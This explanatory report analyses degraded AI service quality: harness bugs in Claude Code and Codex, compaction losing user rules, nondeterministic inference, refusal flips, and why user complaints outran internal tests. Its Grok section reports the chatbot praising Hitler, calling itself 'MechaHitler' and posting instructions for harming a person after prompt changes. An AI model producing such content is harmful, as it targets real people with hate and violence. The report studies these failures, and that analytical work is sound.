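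The faulty code passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and *dogfooding* (use of the product by the company's own staff). One possible reason is that turn 3 in the example looks the same with and without the bug, so a test that idled for an hour and then sent a single message would have passed.

Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One was a server-side message queuing experiment that ran only for Anthropic staff. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. If customers also received the display change, many of them may never have had the bug. Anthropic does not say what share of sessions the bug affected.

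Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix in version 2.1.101. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The company called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions.

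### The length limit

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. The line told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the wording for several weeks, saw no drop in scores on its usual evaluations and released it with the model on 16 April.

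During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line in the 20 April release. The drop is plausible, since a model's own text becomes input for its next steps, and Anthropic had noted that Opus 4.7's wordiness helps it with hard problems. But the drop could also be due to chance. On a test of 500 tasks that a model passes 80 percent of the time, two independent runs differ by three points or more about one time in four. A similar drop in two models makes chance less likely, but Anthropic has not published the size of the test or the results of the other evaluations.

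InfoQ reported that, after the repair, a Reddit user still found instructions in the prompt telling the model to be brief. The user quoted the words "short and concise", which are not in the line Anthropic published, so this was probably a different instruction. Other Reddit users complained that Claude Code hands subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected and shows this only in its detailed logs.

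### Thirty-five versions of one harness

Anthropic's case covers one company over seven weeks. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect systematically in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*. They connected 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, to the same model and gave each release the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

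The releases did not get significantly better at fixing bugs, and some early ones did better than later ones. Later versions used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. The researchers traced specific drops in quality to individual code changes, all of which had passed the project's automated checks. Changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context were most often associated with a decline.

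With only fifty tasks and a success rate of 50 percent, each release's score has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. The rise in token use is much harder to explain by chance.

### Repeated summaries in Codex

OpenAI also found a problem with context management when it investigated Codex in October 2025. Codex shortens a long history by having the model summarise it, which OpenAI calls *compaction*. Tibo reported that a growing share of sessions used compaction, and that evals confirmed that the model did worse the more times a session had been compacted. Average quality could therefore fall without any new bug if users worked in longer sessions.

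The likely reason is that each new summary includes a summary of the previous one. *CliffCompaction* (2026), which proposes an alternative, describes details being distorted or lost through repeated summarization. Summary quality also matters. In an experiment in *CompactionRL* (2026), replacing only the model that wrote the summaries raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified from 49.0 to 55.5 percent.

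OpenAI changed Codex to avoid summaries of summaries and added a warning that long conversations and repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. It advised users to start new conversations where possible.

Compaction seems to hurt later models less, at least on benchmarks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran several models in one harness and varied how full the context could get before compaction. On PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex (400,000-token window) scored 0.38 when compaction started at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it started at 260,000 or later. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, each did about equally well at every setting.

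The researchers also tried deleting the model's reasoning before each summary, which resembles what the Claude Code bug did. GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but the score of Opus 4.6, one of the two models the bug affected, did not fall. This is only weak evidence that the bug was harmless, because the test used three papers with two runs each and deleted reasoning only when the context was full, while Claude Code deleted it at every turn.

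An agent can also score well after compaction even though it has lost some of the user's rules. It can reread its files to recover the state of its work, but the rules may exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues used two tasks in which the agent had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. A rule that made it into the first summary therefore had a good chance of lasting. If every summary had lost a third of the remaining rules, fewer than 2 percent would have survived all ten. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

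### An environment variable that disappeared

As part of a thorough investigation, OpenAI's team compared the raw tokens that reached the engine over several months and found two extra but harmless newline characters around the tool descriptions. The investigation still missed a fault that had been in Codex since 1 October, a month before the report came out.

A user found the bug in January 2026. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, explains that OpenAI had added a security routine that ran before the main Codex program started. The routine deleted certain *environment variables*, which are settings that a program passes on to any program it starts. The deleted variables included `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` and `DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH`, which tell the operating system where to look for shared code libraries.

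If a user keeps a fast mathematics library in an unusual folder and Codex runs a script that needs it, the system can't find the library without the variable and may load a slow one instead. The script still gives the right answer without an error message, and the variable looks correct when the user checks it outside Codex. In johnzfitch's test, a matrix calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it. He also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work that should have run on a GPU, but gives no measurements for them. In its release notes, OpenAI confirmed slowdowns of "10x+" and thanked him for the investigation.

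The fault could make the agent look worse even though it did not affect the model's calculations. A command that runs ten times too slowly may hit a time limit, and the agent then has to try again or give up. Tibo had described sessions in which the model retried tasks with longer and longer time limits, and he attributed this to the model's persistence. The missing variables may have caused some of those retries.

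OpenAI's evals had covered every version of Codex from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, the first with the fault. They presumably missed it because their tasks did not depend on libraries in unusual places. Developers were also unlikely to see it in their own debug builds, because the routine did not run there. According to the note on the fix, *remove existing process hardening from Codex CLI*, OpenAI had added the routine as a precaution, not in response to a known security problem. OpenAI merged the fix on 9 January, one day after johnzfitch's report and 100 days after the first faulty release.

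### Grok's extremist posts

Product software can change how a model behaves as well as how capable it is. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and repeated conspiracy theories and antisemitic tropes, Gold reported for CNN in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler" and published instructions for harming a particular person, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*.

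The page *groks instructies* reproduces xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated a "code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it described as independent of the underlying language model. The update unexpectedly added obsolete instructions to those the model received. xAI noticed the posts the next morning and switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. It said that no other service using its Grok models was affected, which is consistent with a cause outside the model's weights.

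Engineers tested the added instructions and blamed three of them. One was to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another was to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI found that in a thread of hateful posts, these instructions led Grok to match the earlier posts instead of answering responsibly or refusing, though in an ordinary thread they might only have made it blunt and chatty.

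The company says it tests each new model alone and again after connecting it to the bot, including with *red-teaming*, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It doesn't say whether the 7 July update went through any of these tests. Even a model that had passed them would have been working that night under different instructions from those it was tested with, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on testing before release.

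xAI's account may be incomplete. The Wall Street Journal found that on 6 July, a day before the update, the company had published a new instruction that Grok "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could support them. xAI removed that line on the evening of 8 July, but its explanation does not mention it. The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanations "easily falsified", according to a report that Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xai apologizes for groks extremist antisemitic posts* reproduces.

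Both candidate causes are instructions in the prompt, so the doubts are more about which instructions were to blame, and whether xAI had chosen them, than about whether the weights had changed. The weights still mattered, because a model trained more firmly against hate speech might have refused to produce it under the same instructions. xAI deleted the obsolete instructions, tested the bot on simulated versions of the threads that had triggered the behavior, and promised to publish its new system prompt.

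## Why identical requests already give different answers

A language model may give two different answers to the same prompt even when nothing is broken. This happens even at temperature zero, where the sampler makes no random draws, because the chip doesn't always add the same numbers in the same order. Anyone looking for a fault has to distinguish it from this normal variation.

### The order of addition

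In ordinary arithmetic, (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), but on a computer it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company published in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0 \qquad\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

The computer keeps only about 16 significant digits here, so in the first sum, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ changes nothing, and the subtraction then gives 0. In the second sum, the large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. In another example from the post, eight numbers whose true sum is zero give 102 different totals depending on the order in which they are added.

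A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single internal value, and the order can depend on the size of the batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, describe a kernel that adds four numbers for each request. If the batch contains one request, the kernel splits its numbers between two processing units so that neither sits idle, then combines the two partial sums. If the batch contains four requests, there is enough work to give each unit whole requests, so each unit adds the numbers from left to right. Suppose the numbers are 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the chip keeps three significant digits:

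| Requests in the batch | Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) | 101 |
| 4 | ((100 + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4 | 100 |

The exact sum is 101.2. Both results come from correct programs, and the difference between them is ordinary rounding.

Batch size depends on how many people are using the server, so a user's answer can depend on other people's traffic, though not on the content of their requests. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that requests in a batch affect each other's rounding only through the way the chip divides up the work.

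### Why thread order is not the cause

Engineers often attributed the variation to thread scheduling instead. A GPU runs many threads at once, and if each adds its result to a total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition is random. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave this as part of the explanation in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*.

Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for the forward pass, the calculation that turns the input tokens into scores. Threads add in random order only if the kernel uses an *atomic add*, and the forward pass normally has none. A large batch keeps every processing unit busy without splitting sums, and when a kernel does have to split a sum, it can combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of performance. The post's test multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and gets the same bits every time.

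*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) extends the result to whole models. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the inputs, hardware, software, number format and division of work across GPUs were the same. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would therefore repeat its answers, but no single user can arrange that.

Thread order can still matter after the forward pass. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) found that when two tokens tie exactly for first place in the engine LMDeploy, a race between threads determines which one is chosen.

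### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model. It got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City.

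The company then switched to *batch-invariant* kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batch size had caused the variation, because any variation from random thread order would have persisted.

These kernels are slower. In a separate speed test with the much smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel.

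### How rounding changes a word

Rounding differences are so small that they change the chosen token only when the two most likely tokens nearly tie. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the most likely token from a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, at 32,640 points in text, processing each text alone and then in a batch of 32. The test used fp16, a 16-bit format with three more binary digits of precision than bf16. The token changed at 62 points, or 0.19 percent. At all 62, the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3 percent of all points. No tokens changed when the researchers repeated the run without changing the batch.

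The noise was exactly eight times as large in bf16 as in fp16, which is expected because bf16 has three fewer binary digits of precision. In a direct comparison of formats, batching changed 320 choices in bf16, 45 in fp16 and none in fp32.

Yuan and colleagues report a near-tie in which the most likely next word changed between runs. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64. The probabilities in the first run correspond to a logit gap of 0.125, which is a single bf16 step for logits near 20, so one rounding could have removed the lead "know" had.

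One changed token often changes the rest of the answer. If each token had an independent 0.19 percent chance of changing, a 500-token answer would have a 61 percent chance of at least one change. Gond and colleagues found that two runs of the same request often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they rarely matched again for long.

Outputs can also diverge early. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested three models of four to eight billion parameters. In bf16, changing only the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1 percent of prompts and the 20th for 25 percent. In fp32, the tokens never differed.

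A larger batch doesn't necessarily cause more variation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates this with one prompt. Running it in a batch of eight changed the answer from the 58th token, but batches of 32 and 128 gave the same answer as running it alone. Kernel libraries have only a few ways of ordering a sum, so two batch sizes may use the same one.

When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used 512-token texts, batching did not change the gap between the top two scores at any of the three sizes they tried. With 256-token texts, it changed the gap at more than half of all points. An engineer who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the server always gives the same answer to identical requests.

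### How far benchmark scores move

Yuan and colleagues ran each benchmark under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always with greedy decoding. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the standard deviation of the score across the 12 settings was:

| Benchmark | bf16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (30 competition problems) | 9.15 points | 0 |
| MATH500 (500 problems) | 1.04 points | 0.12 points |

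The standard deviation on AIME amounts to fewer than three problems, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, more than 90 percent of the answers differed at some point between settings in bf16, compared with 2.2 percent in fp32. The score moved by only about a point because most of these differences either didn't affect the final result or cancelled out.

Averaging over repeated attempts also reduces the variation. With random sampling in bf16, the standard deviation across six settings was 1.7 points with 16 attempts at each AIME problem and 0.37 points with 64. In fp32 with 64 attempts, it was 0.74 points, so the more precise format no longer had a visible advantage.

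Pape and colleagues found much larger differences when they ran the same weights on different inference engines. The same DeepSeek model scored 78.47 percent on GSM8K, the school maths test, with the Transformers library, but 61.87 percent with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Most of this gap came from an extra start token that Ollama added to the prompt and a repetition penalty that it applied by default, rather than from rounding. The penalty presumably hurts a model that has to restate numbers as it works. Removing it raised the score by 11.67 points, and removing the extra token raised the score by 7.35.

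The numerical effects they isolated were smaller and had no consistent direction. For example, switching off the reuse of cached prompts, which changes the order of addition, raised the DeepSeek model's score on the science test GPQA by 3.54 points (seven of 198 questions) in Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 points (one question) in llama.cpp. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) likewise found, in a smaller comparison, that engines differed by a few problems in either direction and that every divergence began at a near-tie.

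### How often refusals change

A near-tie can also occur when a model is deciding whether to refuse a harmful request. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested three small models at different batch sizes. Automatic scoring reported a changed result in 0.51 percent of safety tests and 0.14 percent of ordinary capability tests, which suggested that safety behaviour was more fragile. But a reviewer read 63 of the candidate changes and found that only 17 were real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16 percent.

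In a larger test with 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39 percent, and safety results changed about as often as capability results. In that test, 159 changes went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. A third test varied which other requests shared the batch, and 28 of its 31 changes went towards compliance. That imbalance deserves a follow-up, but Kadadekar could confirm in only 22 percent of cases that the requests had run together.

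Good evidence links the changes to rounding for these models. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose results had changed before. Twenty-two changed again with standard kernels, and none did with batch-invariant kernels.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a much higher rate, with 5 to 12 percent of prompts, depending on the model, flipping between refusal and compliance across five runs at temperature zero. The automatic judge caused some of these flips, including at least nine of one model's 81, and Kadadekar's manual review suggests that its true share could be larger. At temperature one, 12 to 24 percent of prompts flipped, so ordinary sampling changes refusals more often than rounding does.

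The choice of engine may matter more than batch size. Pape and colleagues found that, for the DeepSeek model, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals) varied by 8.9 points between engines. They traced causes only on the maths and science tests, not on the jailbreaks, so hidden defaults like Ollama's could explain much of this gap.

Some operators also monitor a model with *probes*, small classifiers that take its internal values as input. Khatri found that numerical differences changed only 0.076 percent of the probes' classifications on a prompt. Where the generated text had diverged, 12.9 percent changed, but the probes were then classifying different text.

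### When noise becomes a shift

*Rounding noise* changes individual answers but not average quality, while a *systematic shift* changes the average. Suppose a model answers 1,000 test questions under two configurations, and 100 results differ. If 50 answers became correct and 50 became incorrect, the score is the same, but if 20 became correct and 80 became incorrect, it has fallen by six percentage points. Because 100 results differ in both cases, detecting the shift requires comparing how many answers got better with how many got worse.

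Batch-size effects look like noise. Khatri compared a model's internal values at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and found that they differed by about the same amount between every pair of sizes, as if each size had introduced its own random rounding errors. If larger batches had pushed the values steadily in one direction, sizes 4 and 16 would have differed the most.

Rounding causes a shift when the errors stop cancelling. On the three-digit chip, adding 0.4 to 100 a thousand times gives 100 instead of 500, because every step rounds down. Gu and colleagues attributed 19.4 percent of silent errors to precision problems alone, and these problems include errors that build up in bf16 sums. A shift can also occur when two parts of a program round the same number differently and the program then compares the results. Anthropic's sampler dropped the most likely token for this reason.

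A number can also be too large for its format. The largest value fp16 can hold is 65,504. When Khatri ran Gemma 3 4B in fp16, the model's internal values exceeded this limit and every score became "not a number".

Small shifts are hard to distinguish from noise. If a new kernel lowers a model's true accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, that amounts to about one question on GSM8K, far less than the usual noise.

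### The cost of identical answers

Engineers can remove the noise, but so far this has always slowed inference. SGLang has a deterministic mode that uses batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that in a test of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced only one. Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24 to 36 percent on large jobs. When only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

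Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the fast kernels, then rechecks them in groups of fixed size and discards everything after the first mismatch. It produced 911 tokens per second in the same test because it checked only the request that needed a repeatable answer. *MarginGate* (2026) goes further and checks only the tokens where the top two scores are nearly tied.

Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch size constant. Their system processes each prompt alone, then fills empty places in the decode batch with dummy requests, so the order of addition never changes. It achieved 15 to 324 percent more throughput than batch-invariant kernels.

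More precise arithmetic also helps. Yuan and colleagues stored the weights in bf16 but calculated in fp32, which kept divergence below 3.4 percent and used 34 percent less memory than running entirely in fp32. Retraining looks less promising. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to widen the gap between its top two scores, which reduced the share of differing answers from 53.8 to 38.1 percent but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

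### What bit-for-bit reproducibility would catch

On an ordinary server, rounding alone can change the answer to an identical request, even at temperature zero. If a service always returned exactly the same answer, a single different one would prove that something had changed. Engineers could then detect defective chips and faults that come and go with load or timing, such as GLM-5's delayed cache writes or Anthropic's top-k bug.

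A reproducible answer can still be wrong. Gemma 3's faulty attention code in vLLM would have passed a reproducibility test, and so would a wrong chat template or Ollama's repetition penalty, because each produces the same bad answer every time. To find these faults, engineers need to compare the output with a correct answer or with that of a trusted version of the model.

The guarantee is also narrow, because Zhao and colleagues exclude any change of hardware, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs per model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) extends the guarantee to different numbers of GPUs. But two implementations can each repeat their own results perfectly and still produce different results from each other, as *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out. Anthropic therefore couldn't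 expect results from its three types of chip to match bit for bit, even if each type were fully repeatable.

Software updates pose the same difficulty, because a harmless new kernel may change the bits just as a faulty one does. Engineers therefore have to test whether the answers after an update are worse on average. Both Anthropic's TPU bugs and ChatGPT's gibberish began with a deliberate software change.

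## Why users noticed before internal tests did

A company that serves a language model tests it before each release and has far more data than any customer. Yet in the three cases with the fullest public record, customers complained for weeks before the company explained what was wrong. The cases are Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025, the Codex investigation that autumn, and the three changes to Claude Code in 2026.

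### Three timelines

| | Claude, 2025 | Codex, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known fault | 5 August | not dated | 4 March |
| First complaints | early August | mid-September | soon after 4 March |
| Investigation | late August | announced 24 October | early March |
| Company's explanation | 29 August (Opus 4 and 4.1), 9 September (Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5) | 31 October | 23 April |
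| Last fix | 18 September | several still to come on 31 October | week of 20 April |

Anthropic publicly confirmed the Sonnet 4 routing bug 35 days after it began. Tibo dates the Codex complaints to around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September, about 46 days before his team's report. The Claude Code postmortem came 50 days after the first change.

Because the faults overlapped, official statements were misleading even when they were accurate. According to IsDown's copy of the notice, Anthropic marked its first incident, which affected the Opus models, as resolved early on 30 August 2025. The Sonnet 4 routing bug had its worst hour the next day, when anyone who had read the notice had good reason to think the trouble was over.

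Anthropic was investigating complaints by early March 2026, so two of the three changes to Claude Code went out during the investigation. The company could immediately confirm that its API and inference layer were working properly. That narrowed the search to the product software, but it still took until April.

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, so in that case users and the company disagreed only about how much the loss mattered. The tests caught none of the other faults.

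### How many answers a test needs

In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic gave several reasons for finding the bugs late. The most basic was that its tests weren't sensitive enough. Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also made spot checks, and the company released changes to a small group first. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting".

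Some arithmetic shows how hard that would have been. Suppose a model passes 80 percent of a benchmark's questions, and a fault cuts this to 70 percent on the requests it affects. If the fault affects 0.8 percent of requests, the average falls by 0.008 × 10 = 0.08 points. To distinguish such a fall from chance, an engineer compares two *arms*, one set of answers from before the suspected change and one from after it. Each arm needs roughly

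$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

answers. Here *p* is the normal pass rate (0.8) and *d* is the fall in the average, written as a fraction. The value of *z*ₐ is 1.96 if the engineer accepts a false alarm in 5 percent of comparisons where nothing has changed (5 percent significance). The value of *z*ᵦ is 0.84 if she wants to catch a real fall 80 percent of the time (80 percent power). With these values the formula reduces to about 2.51/*d*².

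| Share of requests affected | Fall in the average | Answers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (the peak on Bedrock) | 0.018 points | 78 million |
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4 at first) | 0.08 points | 3.9 million |
| 16% (Sonnet 4 in the worst hour) | 1.6 points | 9,800 |
| 100% | 10 points | 250 |

(The last figure is a little low, because scores vary more at 70 percent than at 80. The exact number is about 290.)

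The number of answers needed to detect a fault grows with the inverse square of the share of requests affected, so a fault that affects a twentieth as many requests takes 400 times as many answers. GSM8K, a school maths test, has 1,319 questions, so collecting 3.9 million answers would mean running all of it about 3,000 times in each arm of the comparison. No company does that after a routine change. A company could easily collect the 9,800 answers needed when the fault affected 16 percent of requests, but that share applied to a single hour, and the test would have had to run in that hour.

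These figures depend on an assumed drop in pass rate, because Anthropic never published the actual one. If the wrong servers had cut the pass rate by 40 points instead of ten, 245,000 answers would have been enough at the 0.8 percent stage. Asking the same questions in both arms also reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If one result in ten normally differs between two healthy runs, the 3.9 million drops to about 1.2 million questions per arm, which is still far more than ordinary tests use.

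### What an affected user sees

Anthropic's routing was sticky, so a user sent to the wrong server tended to stay there and experience the full ten-point drop all day.

Ten points is still not much for one person to notice. Over 50 tasks, a user on a healthy server should expect ten failures and a user on a faulty one 15. But about 6 percent of users on healthy servers will also have 15 or more failures, purely through bad luck. Suppose that 100,000 people each try 50 tasks, that each of them stays on one server, and that everyone with at least 15 failures complains:

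| Users on faulty servers | Complaints from them | Complaints from unlucky users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 6,070 | 6,070 |
| 800 (0.8%) | 440 | 6,020 | 6,460 |
| 16,000 (16%) | 8,850 | 5,100 | 13,950 |

At 0.8 percent, complaints rise by only about 6 percent, and 93 percent of the people complaining are on a working server. At 16 percent, complaints more than double and most are justified. The real numbers were surely different, but the pattern matches what happened. Anthropic wrote that it could hardly tell the early August reports from the usual variation in feedback, and that negative reports then jumped on 29 August.

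So user complaints can signal a bug even if most of them are mistaken. Users' requests also all go through the real router at real load, and they include the long sessions that tests often leave out. People notice the kind of error as well as the number. A Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer is clearer evidence of a bug than five extra failed tasks, which could be bad luck.

### Anthropic's other explanations

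Anthropic pointed out that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a fault may not change a task's final score. This is probably true, but the same ability should also protect users. It explains why users noticed what the tests missed only if Claude is less likely to recover fully in users' work, as is the case in long sessions. If Claude recovers from 95 percent of its mistakes, it will still pass a short test with one mistake 95 percent of the time, but it will recover from every mistake in a session with 40 only 13 percent of the time. Users also have to watch the recovery and pay for its tokens, neither of which affects a pass-or-fail score.

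Where the tests ran also mattered. After the Sonnet 4 routing bug, Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on its true production systems, which implies that earlier evaluations had not fully covered them. A test that sends its questions straight to a chosen server bypasses the router, so it can't detect routing errors no matter how many answers it collects. This explains very well why tests would miss the routing bug. It also partly explains why they would miss the top-k bug, which appeared only at certain batch sizes, because a test running alone on a quiet server may never produce those sizes.

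Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, blamed an "apparent absence of unit tests", which Anthropic hadn't mentioned. (A unit test automatically checks one small piece of a program.) He noted that the published test program for the compiler bug only printed its results, without checking them. The criticism is partly fair, because approximate top-k should always keep the most likely token, and a program can check that for thousands of random inputs without any benchmark. But the fault appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations, so a test of top-k by itself might have passed.

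Privacy rules also hindered the investigation. Anthropic limits how and when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. A complaint on Reddit may describe a bad answer without including the conversation, so engineers can't examine the answer itself. This matters a lot for diagnosis but less for detection, because an engineer who reads one fluent wrong answer can't tell whether it came from a faulty sampler or an unlucky draw. OpenAI's experience with Codex is consistent with this. After engineers gained the ability to trace reported conversations to the hardware, they began sorting through more than 100 issues a day and still found no single large cause.

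Anthropic also blamed the variety of the symptoms, which differed by bug and by platform and so "didn't point to any single cause". This must have been a serious problem from 25 August, because three bugs were soon active at once. But it can't explain the failure to find the cause in the previous 20 days, when only the routing bug was active. The differences between platforms might even have helped. Neither TPU bug affected Bedrock or Vertex AI, so sorting complaints by platform would have pointed towards Anthropic's own servers. One Hacker News commenter who used Claude Code through Vertex AI "never noticed any degradation", and inferred that online complaints had exaggerated the problem. Another replied by citing the figure of 30 percent of Claude Code users.

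The company knew that complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them with particular changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers didn't immediately suspect that day's load-balancing change because it looked routine. They deployed a fix six days later. This explanation covers the period when the bug did the most damage. It is also the one that reflects worst on the company, since comparing a graph of complaints with a list of recent changes might have been enough to connect the two.

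Such a list can be very long, though. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI removed over 60 *feature flags*, switches that turn a change on or off for some or all users, and was removing 80 more. Sixty independent on-off switches allow more than 10¹⁸ combinations, so two customers of the same product may well be running different software. The team also reviewed more than 100 past code changes to the API that passes Codex's requests to the model.

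Anthropic had other problems that summer that could make signs of a new one harder to notice. Todd Underwood, its head of reliability, wrote in a post quoted by InfoQ that the company had already had capacity and reliability problems during much of July and August. Users annoyed by outages were probably also more willing to complain about answers.

### Staff on a different version

In 2026, neither internal use nor evals at Anthropic reproduced the Claude Code problems at first, partly because some staff used a version meant for testing new features instead of the one customers had.

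OpenAI had a similar gap. Tibo's team saw no immediate sign of a decline, either in its own use of Codex or in its main product metrics. As part of the investigation, the company moved all employees to the same setup as outside users, so at least some must have been using a different one before.

Even when a company's staff use the public version, they are a small sample. If the router had treated 500 Anthropic employees like any other Sonnet 4 users in early August 2025, and each had stayed on one server, about four would have been on a faulty server.

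### The case against trusting complaints

Companies have some reason to be slow to believe such reports, which, as Willison (2025) noted, often turn out to be unfounded.

In August 2024, many Reddit users agreed with a post claiming that Claude "absolutely got dumbed down recently" (The Decoder, *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*). The poster wrote that Claude now forgot tasks quickly and struggled with basic coding. Anthropic replied that an initial investigation had found no widespread issues and that it had made no changes to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or its inference pipeline (quoted in Willison, 2024).

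That reply is decent but inconclusive evidence against a new fault in serving. One user had complained specifically about the web interface, and the quoted statement didn't cover the product software around the model, where the faults of 2026 turned out to be. A fault in 0.8 percent of requests also wouldn't have counted as "widespread".

The best-known dispute of this sort concerned GPT-4. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) reports that users accused OpenAI in the second half of 2023 of making the model "dumber" over time. OpenAI denied making major changes after release. Many observers attributed the complaints to users' expectations, because a new model impresses people at first and they notice its flaws later.

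Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley did find a difference between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The later one was far worse at recognising prime numbers. But critics pointed out that the original test had used only primes. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always that it wasn't, so neither could really do the task. The model's habits had changed more than its abilities. For someone whose program relied on the old habits this was still a loss, and both sides of the argument could claim to be right. (The two versions had different weights, so the dispute was not about infrastructure.)

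People can also perceive a decline when nothing about the service has changed. During the Claude complaints of 2025, some users suggested that conversations had grown too long for the model to handle well, or that the complainers' programs had become more complicated. GPT-5 also came out two days after the Sonnet 4 bug began, and Willison (2025) considered it the first rival in over a year to feel competitive with Claude for writing code. A developer who tried both might have thought less of Claude afterwards, even when using a server with no bug.

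Users were better at noticing faults than at explaining them. In 2025 many suspected deliberate throttling or a switch to a version of the model with less precise weights. The causes Anthropic published don't look like cost-cutting. For instance, sending short requests to servers set up for million-token contexts would hardly have saved money.

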